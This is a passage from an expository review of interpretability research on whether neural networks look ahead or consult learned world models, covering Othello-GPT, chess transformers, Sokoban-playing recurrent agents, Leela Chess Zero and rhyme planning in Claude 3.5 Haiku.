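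The random-play version's training does not reward it for going further. If a position has ten legal moves, each is equally likely to come next, so the best prediction gives each a probability of one tenth, whether it wins or loses the game. Comparing where the moves lead would therefore not improve the network's predictions.

Li and colleagues' maps of the network fit this account. They edited each square in turn and measured how much the probability of the top move fell. In the network trained on random games, the move's probability depended almost entirely on the squares that made it legal, whereas in the one trained on championship games it also depended on many others, as expected of a network trained to predict expert moves. Looking ahead might help with that task, but so might knowing which positions experts like, and the maps can't distinguish the two.

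Othello-GPT does not have to predict consequences to find the legal moves, even though a move is legal only if it would flip a disc. A neuron can detect the pattern "empty, yours, mine" along a line without representing D4 after its disc has flipped. The pattern is already on the present board, so the network can apply a stored rule that links it to legality.

### A chess network that imitates weak players

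Predicting chess games between people takes more than knowing which moves are legal. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained transformers to predict the next character in the written records of 16 million games from the website Lichess. The larger one made legal moves 99.8 percent of the time and won 64 percent of its games against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a strong chess program. In a sample of 100 games, every one had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so the model wasn't reproducing games from memory.

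A linear probe of the trained network identified the contents of 99.6 percent of squares, compared with about 75 percent for a probe of an untrained network. Another probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5 percent accuracy, compared with 69.3 percent for the untrained network. The training data contained no ratings, but a player's strength helps predict the next move.

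Karvonen edited both kinds of information. In 5,000 positions, he erased the piece that the network was about to move from its represented board, leaving the written record unchanged. The edit raised the share of the network's moves that were legal on a board without that piece from about 41 percent to as much as 92 percent. Without the edit, the network usually tried to move the missing piece. The edits also blurred the network's representation of some other pieces, which may explain some of the remaining illegal moves.

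Karvonen then added a pattern of activity for "strong player". This raised the larger network's win rate only from 69.6 to 72.3 percent in games from the normal starting position, but from 16.7 to 43.2 percent in games that began with twenty random moves. He suggests that the random moves resembled those of weak players, so the network predicted weak moves to follow.

If he is right, the network could have played better all along, but it was trained to continue the game plausibly and did so even when that meant losing. It uses the board and the players' strength to predict a likely move, and neither edit tests whether it compares the positions its moves would lead to. Stronger evidence on that point comes from networks built to win. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found representations of future moves in one such network (*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*).

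### Whether updating the board is a transition model

After every move, Othello-GPT's internal activity represents the new board, almost always correctly. Some authors would call that a world model without further argument. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) broadly defines a world model as an internal state that changes in roughly the same way as the process that generates the data. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes Othello itself as a process that updates a board, and concludes that the network learned a hidden model of the rules and the board.

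A transition model is more specific. With b for the board and m for a move, it has the form

bₜ₊₁ = T(bₜ, mₜ₊₁)

Othello-GPT instead computes a board from the whole list of moves:

bₜ = F(m₁, m₂, …, mₜ)

An engineer could use Othello-GPT as a transition model, just as MuZero's search uses its dynamics function. For each legal move, a program could add the move to the list of moves played, run the network again, read the new board with a probe and count the discs. It could then play the move with the best count. But the program would be choosing the moves to try and comparing the results. Othello-GPT by itself produces the new board only after somebody has added the move to the list.

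Even inside the network, the update doesn't work like T. A transformer processes all the moves in a list in parallel, one layer at a time, and each layer can use only what earlier layers computed about previous moves. The network therefore can't finish the board for move 20 in time to use it in computing the board for move 21. Nanda and colleagues point out that updating one finished board after another would take as many layers as there are moves, up to 60, and the network has only eight layers.

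Nanda and colleagues could read from the network which discs the latest move had flipped. Removing this information for one disc made the network's predictions fit a board on which that disc hadn't flipped, and the average number of errors measured against that board fell from 1.69 to 0.49. This is the closest the Othello work comes to showing that the network represents the consequences of a move, but the move had already been made.

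Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, looked inside the network for information about the rules as well as the board. Linear probes could separate legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish among moves onto occupied squares, moves that flip nothing and moves out of turn. The researchers also gave the network games containing an illegal move and measured how far its activity shifted from one move to the next. A score based on these shifts ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The network therefore carries some information about whether a move broke the rules. The paper leaves to future work whether changing this information would change the network's predictions.

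To show that a network applies its knowledge to moves not yet made, researchers would have to keep the list of moves fixed and use simple probes to find activity that represents the board after C4 and the board after another legal move. As in the test with the red and blue doors, they would then edit one of these predictions to make that board much worse for the player, and see whether the network now favours the other move. This would be very unlikely to work with a network trained on random play, which should give all legal moves the same probability whatever they lead to. The experiment needs a network trained to win, or at least to predict people who are trying to win.

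### Testing coherence with taxi routes

A network can predict legal moves nearly perfectly without representing the state of the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

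They therefore proposed two tests that look at longer sequences. In the first, two different lists of moves lead to the same state, and the network should accept the same continuations after both. The test samples 30 continuations, and the network fails for that pair if it accepts even one continuation after the first list but not the second. In the second test, the lists lead to different states, and the network should identify continuations that are legal in only one of them.

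Vafa and colleagues' main example was a set of transformers trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Given a starting point and a destination, each network had to produce the turns. One network, trained on shortest routes, produced the shortest possible route for 97 percent of new pairs of places. A probe could read the taxi's current intersection 91 percent of the time. But when they reconstructed the street map implied by a network's routes, they got streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. They also replaced some of the networks' turns with other legal turns, as a detour might.

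The table gives the results for the taxi networks and for Li and colleagues' two Othello networks. The last column gives the results when every step has a 10 percent chance of a random detour.

| Network and training data | Recognises the same state | Distinguishes different states | Valid routes or games with detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Taxi, random walks | 50% | 100% | 100% |
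| Othello, championship games | 0% | 27% | 5% |
| Othello, random play | 98% | 100% | 97% |

The random-play version of Othello-GPT passed every test, although people often cite this work as evidence against world models in sequence-trained networks. The networks that did worst had learned from sensible behaviour. The shortest routes across Manhattan contain almost no pointless turns, so the first taxi network had little chance to learn what to do after one. Its good routes resemble the stored turns in the two-route maze, which stopped working when somebody closed a passage.

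The first test may be too strict for networks trained on human play. Karvonen's network should predict different moves from the same position if one game suggests strong players and the other weak ones. A continuation can then be acceptable after one list of moves and too improbable after the other, even if the network represents the same board for both. The taxi network trained on random walks also failed this test half the time, but it handled detours almost perfectly. This objection applies less to the detour results, which count only whether the finished route or game was valid.

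Scale doesn't remove the problem, even when researchers train networks directly on the board. In *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons (2026) trained four kinds of network to output the complete position, including details such as castling rights, after every move of 10 million human games. The largest networks got the complete position right at least 99.95 percent of the time in new human games. In random legal games of the same lengths, their accuracy ranged from 96.6 to 99.0 percent, and in random games of natural length, which run longer, one network's accuracy fell to 61 percent. The rules were the same in all the games, so the networks must have relied partly on what human positions usually look like. Three of the four kinds of network update a running internal state after each move, which is closer to T than what a transformer does. At the smaller sizes, these three did much better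 than the transformer.

A network may also play legally without being able to report the board. In *Tracking World States with Language Models*, Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, an older general-purpose language model, to write out the position after a list of chess moves. They scored each answer by the share of random four-move continuations from the written position that were also legal from the true one. The average fell from about 60 percent after 5 moves to 1.5 percent after 50, although the first move of a continuation was nearly always legal.

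### One algorithm or many local rules

In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) argue that Othello-GPT has no general procedure for flipping discs and instead works out the board with many local rules. One rule is that if A4 has just been played and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the player who moved. This rule doesn't depend on who owned those squares before, so it is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct it. They also found single neurons that detect about three quarters of the 1,036 board patterns relevant to legal moves almost perfectly. They couldn't rule out that the network also has a general procedure, but a collection of rules would explain why it still makes mistakes that a short program would never make.

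Readers replied that a good algorithm may look like this in a transformer. A program that loops over every square also performs a long series of local checks. If a machine ran them all at once, an observer would see only a mass of unrelated rules. Because a transformer can't reuse its finished boards, it may also have to start from guesses that are only probably right and improve them layer by layer.

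The effect of the edits depends little on which side is right, since the later layers respond to the board however the earlier ones produced it. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) also reports that the patterns for different squares and owners share structure, so the code for the board is more orderly than a collection of unrelated facts. But a network that has learned local rules for flipping, separately for each part of the board, may be wrong wherever its training games gave it too few examples, and an agent that relied on it to plan could run into such errors without warning.

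### Legal games that force illegal predictions

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, searched for gaps of this kind in chess. They trained 24 transformers on random games, human games, or games by chess programs, and had an adversary play White against each one. At each turn, the adversary chose the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to some illegal reply. It won if the network ever chose an illegal move.

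The adversary beat every one of the 24 networks in at least some games. Training on random games had worked well for Othello but didn't protect the chess networks. The adversary beat one trained on 10 million random games 97 percent of the time. It beat the network trained on 16 million Lichess games in just under 40 percent of games that began with familiar openings, but in 86 percent of those that began with sixty random moves. The apparent reliability of networks trained on human games therefore came partly from staying in familiar positions.

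This is a demanding standard, because one illegal move loses the game. Even without an adversary, a network with a 1 in 400 chance of making an illegal move on each reply would make at least one in about 17 percent of games with 75 replies. A network that fails the test hasn't fully learned the rules, but its internal board could still be right nearly all the time.

Balogh and Jelasity's more surprising conclusion is that in most of their networks, the decoded board has no causal role in predicting the next move. They give three main reasons:

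- An adversary that tried to make the probe misread the board was weak. It beat the Lichess network in only about 6 percent of games, while the network made an illegal move in 29 percent when it simply played both sides.
- When that adversary did succeed against networks trained on the larger sets of games, the illegal move was usually illegal on the decoded board too. For the Lichess network, this was so about 80 percent of the time. The probe had the right board, and the network broke the rules anyway.
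- In the last layer, the changes in activity that would most improve the probe's reading were almost unrelated to those that would most improve the predicted move.

The second result looks like a real case of a network carrying information without using it. The third is weaker than it seems, because the probes read only the last layer. By then, a network may already have used the board to choose its move and stored that move in a different part of its activations. In Karvonen's larger network, the board was easiest to read in the twelfth of sixteen layers. Karvonen also edited the board state inside his network and its moves changed to fit, a test that Balogh and Jelasity didn't run.

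The two findings are compatible if a network has several ways of choosing a move and only some of them use the board. Nanda and colleagues found signs of this in Othello-GPT. From about the middle of a game, the network often had the right list of legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, perhaps because simpler rules work when few squares are empty. Editing its internal board in these late positions still changed its predictions correctly, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. For the chess networks, researchers could strengthen the correct board that the probe already finds in the middle layers in positions where the adversary wins. If the network then made a legal move, the board would have been influencing its choice too weakly. If it still made the illegal move, something else would be determining its choice.

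## Sokoban agents that plan after training without a model

Othello-GPT was trained on random games, which didn't require it to compare where its moves would lead. But a Sokoban player who doesn't look ahead soon gets stuck, so training a network on reward alone might teach it to look ahead.

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small warehouse and pushes boxes onto targets. The player pushes a box by walking into it, can move only one box at a time, and can't pull. A box in a corner therefore stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these experiments have a playable area of eight squares by eight, with four boxes and four targets. The agent gets a reward of 1 for putting a box on a target, -1 for pushing it off, 10 for finishing the level, and a small penalty for every step.

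### A network laid out like the board

Guez and colleagues built an agent for such puzzles called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Its main part is a stack of three memory layers. Each layer holds 32 grids of numbers, called channels, with one number for every square of the level. The layer updates the number for a square by combining the numbers in the three-by-three patch around it, using a small set of weights called a kernel. The same kernel applies at every square, so what the network learns about boxes in one part of the level also applies elsewhere. Information travels only one square per update, except through some board-wide averages and maximums.

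A tick is one pass through the three layers. The network runs three ticks before each move, for nine layers of computation in sequence, and carries its grids over to the next move. Like MuZero, it has a policy head and a value head, but its training is model-free and does not include predicting the next board.

### More time to think

The agent showed all three properties that Guez and colleagues expected of a planner. It solved 99 percent of new levels of ordinary difficulty, while an agent that ran imagined sequences through an explicit model solved 84 percent. It had trained only on levels with four boxes, but its performance fell by just 3.5 percent on levels with seven. When it trained on only 10,000 levels, it did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on familiar ones, while a smaller version did 33.5 points worse. Explicit search still had an advantage on the hardest levels.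 A tree search guided by a small DRC network solved 94 percent of them in ten hours, while a large DRC agent solved 80 percent in under 48 minutes.

To test whether the agent could use extra time, the researchers made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while its network kept running. This improved its results on medium-difficulty levels by about 5 percent. A simpler recurrent network without the grid layout did not improve.

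The trained agent often delays its first push even when it isn't forced to wait. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues found in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) that it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Most of these circles begin within the first five steps. Making the agent stand still for the first six steps removed about three quarters of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of steps standing still, the agent then followed its original route for at least 30 steps in at least 60 percent of levels. So the circles help mostly by giving the agent time.

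A benefit from extra time is weaker evidence of planning than it may seem. Detailed information crosses the grid one square at a time, so a network like this would need several ticks to recognise a pattern that spans the board, even if it never compared two routes. Bush and colleagues tested the connection with levels in which the agent starts next to a box and a target at the mouth of a corridor. Pushing that box straight onto the target seals off another box and target at the far end. With corridors two squares long, the agent solved at least half of the levels without extra time. It needed two extra steps to do as well when the corridor was ten squares long, and three when it was fourteen. A planned path growing back from the far end would produce this pattern, but slow pattern recognition would also take longer in a longer corridor. To distinguish the two, the researchers had to look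 at what the network was doing during those steps.

### Reading and editing the plan

Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict two facts about each square. The first is whether the agent will later step onto it, and from which direction. The second is whether the agent will later push a box off it, and in which direction. These facts are about the future and depend on what the agent does, unlike the positions of discs on an Othello board. The simplest probes used only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for the square, yet they did far better than probes given the picture of the level. Adding the numbers for neighbouring squares helped little, so the network seems to store its plans for each square in that square's own numbers.

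When drawn as arrows on the level, the predictions usually form connected paths from boxes to targets. They show the routes but not the order of the moves. When the researchers used probes to predict each of the agent's next ten actions, the probes did only slightly better than probes given the picture of the level.

The map also changes before the agent moves. In 1,000 levels, the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave its network 15 extra ticks, and the arrows predicted what it did afterwards more and more accurately. In many examples, paths grew forward from boxes and backward from targets at the same time. Sometimes the network first drew a short route that couldn't work because the agent couldn't get behind the box, then replaced it with a longer one a few ticks later. It drew paths even after the researchers removed the agent from a level. If they added a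 wall across a planned route, the path went around it. If they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the path only sometimes changed. The researchers chose these examples from levels they had designed themselves, so they show that the network can do these things, but not how often it does.

To find out whether the arrows affect behaviour, the researchers built 200 levels where the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without any edits, the agent takes the short route. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction to the first square of the long one. They counted a level as a success only if the agent then solved it by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edits with patterns from untrained probes.

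| Layer edited | Agent's path: trained probe | Agent's path: untrained probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The untrained patterns gave very uneven results, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so the box result for the first layer isn't especially strong. The edits also succeeded less often when the researchers didn't mark the short route as "never". But they marked only one square of the long route, and the network filled in the rest.

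Another of their experiments is more informative about planning. It used 200 further corridor levels, of which the agent had solved none without extra time and most with it. The researchers gave the agent no extra time, but added an arrow at the mouth of the corridor that meant the agent would later step in. They didn't change the plan for the box. When they made this edit in the second layer, the agent usually pushed the box out of the way and solved the level. An edit about a later step had therefore changed the first push in a way that made the later step possible.

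Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) ran their experiments on difficult standard levels instead of specially built ones. Editing the box arrows changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3 percent of cases, or 82.5 percent when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without immediately jamming the box. When they stopped pushing the network toward a poor plan, it usually returned to a better one. But they found no activity that represented how good each plan was, and no sign that the network held several plans at once and compared them. They concluded, with low confidence, that it does not search by generating several plans and picking the best.

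### How the network draws a path

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later found some of the missing mechanism, which they describe in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They examined all 96 of the network's channels by hand and could interpret most of them without a probe. In 59 of the 96, which they call path channels, a strong activation on a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction, or in one of several. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves up to about 50 steps away. The network needs both because two boxes may cross the same square in different directions at different times.

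The paths take shape through a few operations, all of which happen across the whole board at once:

- Kernels that read the picture put the first arrows next to boxes and targets.
- Extension kernels lengthen a path by one square. The forward kernel for "right" adds activity one square to the right, where a pushed box would land, and the backward kernel adds it one square to the left. Weaker kernels let a path turn, so it tends to go straight until something is in the way.
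- Walls and other obstacles put negative numbers into the path channels. These stop a path from growing, and the extension kernels also carry them back along it, which erases its last few arrows.
- On each square, the short-term channels for different directions reduce one another, so the strongest direction suppresses the rest. The researchers call this winner-takes-all.

A small level shows how these operations combine. The box is on square 1, and the agent has enough free floor around these squares to get behind it.

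| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (box) | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | wall | target |

The box can reach the target by going right, right and down. Going down and then right takes it into the wall. Suppose each arrow has one number, which is far simpler than in the real network. Each update adds to an arrow's number half the number of the arrow before it on its route and half that of the arrow after it. The arrows next to the box and the target start at 1, the others start at 0, and the wall stays at −2.

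| Update | Right from 1 | Right from 2 | Down from 3 | Down from 1 | Right from 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| First | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Second | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 | −1 |

At first, nothing on square 1 favours either direction. The paths from the box and the target then meet at square 2 and strengthen each other, while the wall weakens first the arrow on square 4 and then the downward arrow on square 1. The two arrows on square 1 then compete, and each arrow's number is reduced by the other's. Right ends at 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75 and down at 0.75 − 1.5 = −0.75, so the agent pushes the box right. In the real network, the arrows compete throughout, not only at the end.

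Taufeeque and colleagues tested these operations by disrupting them. In a level with two equally good routes, both were visible at first, and then the slightly stronger one suppressed the other. When the researchers set the kernels between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active. In another level, a path growing back from the target ran into a wall, shrank, and grew in another direction. When they made the negative numbers at the wall positive, the network drew its path through the wall. They repeated this edit in 512 levels, at places where an arrow was about to fade next to a negative number. It kept the arrow from fading in 85.1 percent of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9 percent in the short-term ones, where negative numbers also have other functions.

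They also erased what the path channels had carried over from earlier steps, while letting the network recompute the channels from the latest picture. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by only 10.5 percent. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered it by 41.3 percent, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels.

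Finally, they edited channels in 10,000 situations to make the agent take a different action.

| What the researchers edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next action, copied across the whole grid | 99.7% |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent arrows together | 88.1% |
| Box arrows | 86.3% |
| Agent arrows | 53.2% |

The two highest scores are the weakest evidence of planning, because those channels only pass on an action that the network has already chosen. The box arrows are stronger evidence because they describe the whole route. The agent arrows score lower partly because they only affect the action when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test also included moves when it was pushing one.

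### Whether the kernels are a world model

Taufeeque and colleagues say that the extension kernels represent "part of a learned transition model". In the slides for their 2026 conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues go further, labelling the kernels a "Transition (world) model" and presenting the agent as an example of a mesa-optimizer. Bush and colleagues had already suggested that the agent's representations serve as an implicit world model.

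There is a good case for the label. The kernel for "right" connects a box on square 1 to a box on square 2, and the kernel for "down" connects it to square 4. Each maps a position and an action to the next position. The network can chain these steps because it applies the same kernels at each square the path reaches, and the negative numbers at walls rule out impossible pushes.

Arrows also gain strength in a way that resembles the equation for action values, in which an action is worth more if it leads to a place where a good action is available. In the small level, "right from 1" gets stronger because "right from 2" has become stronger. This requires something to specify that a push right from 1 leads to 2, and in this network the kernel does. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the activations to a value function, though they point out several differences.

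However, the network never seems to represent the whole board as it would be after a push. A real push moves the box and the agent together and may open one route or close another, whereas an extension kernel only lengthens a path. Someone could therefore describe the network as following a few rules for drawing paths, such as "go straight, turn at walls, back out of dead ends", which happen to suit a game where boxes move one square at a time. The network does take some wider effects into account. Bush and colleagues saw it drop plans that sent two boxes to the same target, and in the corridor experiment it adjusted a push to suit a later step. Nobody has fully explained how it does this.

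The network also chooses between routes more crudely than a planner would. Taufeeque and colleagues started it with two partly drawn routes, 13 and 7 squares long, each two squares short of the target. It chose the longer one, although every extra step reduces the reward. When they left the longer route three squares short and the shorter one two squares short, it chose the shorter. The network appears to take whichever path connects first and doesn't seem to add up the penalties for each route's steps. It still usually finds the shortest route, because paths grow at about the same speed.

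The two descriptions conflict less than they appear to. The kernels extend a path to the square where a pushed box would land, so they encode where pushed boxes land. They therefore fit the definition of a transition model for the position of a single box, but not for the whole board. This partial model is enough for planning in Bush and colleagues' sense.

The evidence can also be set against the five claims that separate carrying information from consulting a model.

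| Claim | Evidence from the DRC agent |
|---|---|
| Researchers can decode a fact about the world | Strong: probes and single channels show where boxes will go |
| The output depends on it | Strong: edited arrows change the agent's moves |
| Some activity represents future states that depend on the agent's actions | Good for box positions: after an edit to the start of a route, the rest of the path changes too |
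| The network represents such states for more than one option | Good in specially built levels: two routes are visible before one wins |
| The choice changes when the predictions change | Fairly good: removing the signal that a wall blocks a route keeps that route in the plan |

The wall edit comes closest to the test with the red and blue doors, because it changes the network's prediction of what a push will do. But the researchers measured whether a neighbouring arrow survived, not whether the agent then tried to push a box into a wall. A more direct test would alter a kernel so that the network predicted that a push to the right would move a box two squares, then check whether the agent chose the routes that would be best if that were true. Even without that test, the DRC agent is a much clearer case of consulting a model than any of the networks trained on lists of moves.

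### Other networks and other games

The DRC agent is very well suited to this kind of planning. Its grids match the board square for square, and its kernels connect neighbouring squares, just as a push in Sokoban moves a box to a neighbouring square. The boxes and targets are obvious places for paths to start and end.

Similar results appeared in other training runs and network designs. Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more networks of the same design from different random starting points and found path channels and extension kernels in all of them, with broadly similar competition between directions. Bush and colleagues tested one version with a single layer and nine ticks per move, and another with nine layers and one tick. Both represented the same kinds of arrows, and edits could steer both. With extra time, though, the single-layer version solved only 0.8 percent more medium-difficulty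 levels, while the nine-layer version solved 5.3 percent more.

They also examined a ResNet, a common type of image-processing network, with no memory between moves. Its box arrows grew more accurate over about the first ten of its 24 blocks, and editing the arrows again changed its route. So the network can build a path over successive layers instead of successive ticks. But this ResNet also kept a grid that matched the board, so it doesn't show what a network without such a grid would do.

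The evidence from other games is thin. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC agent on a small version of Pac-Man. Their original probe for the agent's path found little. A probe limited to the next 16 steps did better, and the paths it showed often led to a particular goal, such as a pill. They call these results very preliminary and report no experiments that edit the agent's plans in this game.

The method has a limited range even in Sokoban. The trained network can play on larger boards if a different readout replaces its final layers. But in one family of zigzag levels, it succeeded on boards up to 15 squares by 15 and failed from 16 onwards, however much computing time it had. Taufeeque and colleagues traced such failures to activations that fade as a path gets longer. Making certain kernels 1.2 times as strong let the network solve zigzags up to 25 by 25, but stronger settings could trap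 it in a loop. A hand-written search program might take longer on a bigger board, but its record of a route would not fade as the route got longer.

The account of the network is also incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of the channels or explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another. Moving the agent by one square sometimes changes which plan it adopts, for no apparent reason.

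## Looking ahead in chess networks and language models

The Sokoban agent learned from reward alone, but Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess program built on a neural network, learned from a planner. Leela normally searches through possible moves, guided by a policy network that gives each legal move a probability. Its developers trained that network to match the results of earlier searches. The policy network is therefore a real version of the imaginary chess network that emulates a planner, and researchers can check whether it has learned to look ahead.

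### A move two turns away

Jenner and colleagues studied the policy network with the search switched off, so it chooses each move in a single pass through 15 layers. It still reaches a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. The network is a transformer that keeps separate activity for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it stores about a particular square, such as h4.

In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The rook's move is the third, counting each player's turn as one move. The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and dropped those that a weaker version of Leela could solve, because these might not need foresight, and those that Leela itself got wrong. About 22,500 remained.

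For each puzzle, they made a slightly different board, for example by adding or removing a piece. They picked changes that had a large effect on Leela's choice but little effect on the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original board and used activation patching to replace its activity for one square, in one layer, with the activity from the altered board. They measured the drop in the right move's log odds, which for a move with probability p are

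ln( p / (1 − p) )

In layer 10, replacing the activity for the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50 to 13 percent. Replacing the activity for the most damaging other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, enough to take 50 percent to about 37.

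In later layers, the first move's square became important instead. Much of the information seems to travel through one attention head, a component that copies information between squares. Cutting its connection from the third move's square to the first move's square lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of puzzles. Cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

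A simple probe could also identify the third move's square 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for an untrained copy of the network. These results apply only to hard puzzles that Leela solves and that have one clear best line. Most of these puzzles involve a sacrifice. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83 percent of them, compared with 47 percent before filtering. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles.

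Leela's choice of first move depended on what a piece could do after the third move, from a square it hadn't yet reached. This is the most relevant result for simulated consequences. Leela has attention heads that connect squares in the way a particular piece moves, including 29 for rooks. When a rook was due to make the third move, the researchers blocked the rook heads from carrying information away from its new square. Blocking heads in this way lowered the log odds of the first move by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

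This goes well beyond the board states in Othello-GPT. In the example puzzle, only the knight move wins, so moving the rook to h4 immediately would not work. Activity that marks h4 as the square on which to finish the game therefore concerns a position that doesn't exist yet.

### Comparing lines or recognising a combination

A strong human player may sacrifice the knight without calculating, because she has seen the same checkmate before. A network could have learned many such combinations. If it recognised "knight to g6, then rook to h4" as a unit, it would have activity for both moves, and disturbing what it stored about h4 would make it less likely to move the knight. Jenner and colleagues looked only at the best line in each puzzle and didn't test whether Leela compares it with other lines.

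Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined the same network's look-ahead over more moves. Probes could still identify the square of the fifth move, though less accurately. For the seventh move, their accuracy was low but better than on an untrained network. The importance of a future square depended heavily on the pattern of captures. It was greatest when the opponent's reply landed on the square the player had just moved to and the player's next move went elsewhere. It was lowest when the player's next move landed on the same square as the reply. These differences were similar whether the pattern occurred in the first three moves or began two moves later.

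That regularity supports both explanations. A network that chains predictions would reuse the same step at different depths, as the Sokoban network reuses its kernels. But a network that recognises tactical patterns would also respond to the geometry of captures, and might respond to a familiar pattern wherever it appeared in the sequence of moves.

Cruz also collected 609 positions in which Leela gave each of two options a probability of about one half. Disturbing the third move of one line often made the first move of the other more likely. This is some evidence that a network represents future states for more than one option, the fourth of the five claims that separate having information from consulting a model. It is weaker evidence that Leela compares the two outcomes. The probabilities of all legal moves add up to 1, so anything that makes one move less likely must make others more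 likely, even if the two options are just remembered combinations. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't settle whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

A better test would change how Leela represents a piece's moves. Researchers could edit the rook heads so that the network treats a rook on h4 as able to reach only the next two squares. A network that works out consequences should then drop the sacrifice and choose the best move under the edited rule. Cruz suggests a similar experiment without editing the network, by testing it on versions of chess with slightly different rules.

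### When the right move loses out

The network can find a winning line and still not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela's policy network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 hard puzzles in which stopping at some earlier layer would have produced the right move, but the final output was a different one. Many of the winning moves were sacrifices, and the network usually played a quieter move instead.

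The network showed signs of look-ahead even in puzzles it failed to solve. Probes could read the third move in these puzzles with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in puzzles it solved. In one puzzle with a checkmate in two, the network gave the right move a probability of 5.8 percent. Cutting the connection that Jenner and colleagues had found lowered this to 1.0 percent, so the future move was still influencing the output, but not enough for the network to choose the right move.

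The late layers seemed to favour safe moves. When the researchers adjusted the network's activity to put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 percent of these puzzles. The network had not simply learned what its training rewarded, because the search that produces Leela's training targets would have given the right move 93.1 percent of the weight on average.

These puzzles suggest that predictions can influence an agent's choice without determining it. The agent with an accurate map and separate habits did not use its map at all. In Leela, the look-ahead has some influence on the move, but a general preference for safe moves outweighs it. Researchers who found only the look-ahead would therefore predict the wrong move in thousands of positions.

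### A rhyme chosen before the line

The same question applies to language models, which choose words instead of moves. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024, writes rhyming couplets in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

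The researchers trained a second network to break Claude's activity into features, each of which tends to respond to something recognisable, such as a particular word. At the line break, before Claude wrote the second line, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the middle of the line as well as its ending. *What's the plan?* quotes one resulting line, "His hunger was a powerful habit".

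Lindsey and colleagues also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and Claude ended the next line with the inserted word 70 percent of the time. It usually wrote the line to fit that word. For example, it continued a poem about moonlight with "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the carrot poem, inserting "green" anywhere except the line break had no effect. Claude may not plan this way in every poem, because the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined.

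Claude's choice of an ending clearly shapes the words before it. Whether it uses a world model is harder to say, because the environment here is the text itself. If s is the text so far and a is the next word, the transition model is

T(s, a) = s followed by a

This is exact and requires no learning. The hard part is predicting what will come several words later, such as whether a line that begins "His hunger was like" can end with "rabbit" and still make sense. To do that, the language model largely has to predict what it will write itself.

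To simulate consequences, Claude would have to represent roughly how the line would go with each ending, "rabbit" or "habit", and choose between them on that basis. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude represented both candidate words, but they did not find representations of the two possible lines. The "rabbit" features activate other features that favour comparisons such as "like a", but a learned association between the ending and a suitable phrase could explain that. The couplet therefore meets Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning, in which a later word shapes the words before it, but it does not show that Claude compared outcomes.

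Things are different when someone or something else responds to the text. If a language model writes a command for a computer, it next reads the computer's reply, and it needs a model of the computer to predict that reply.

### How common rhyme planning is

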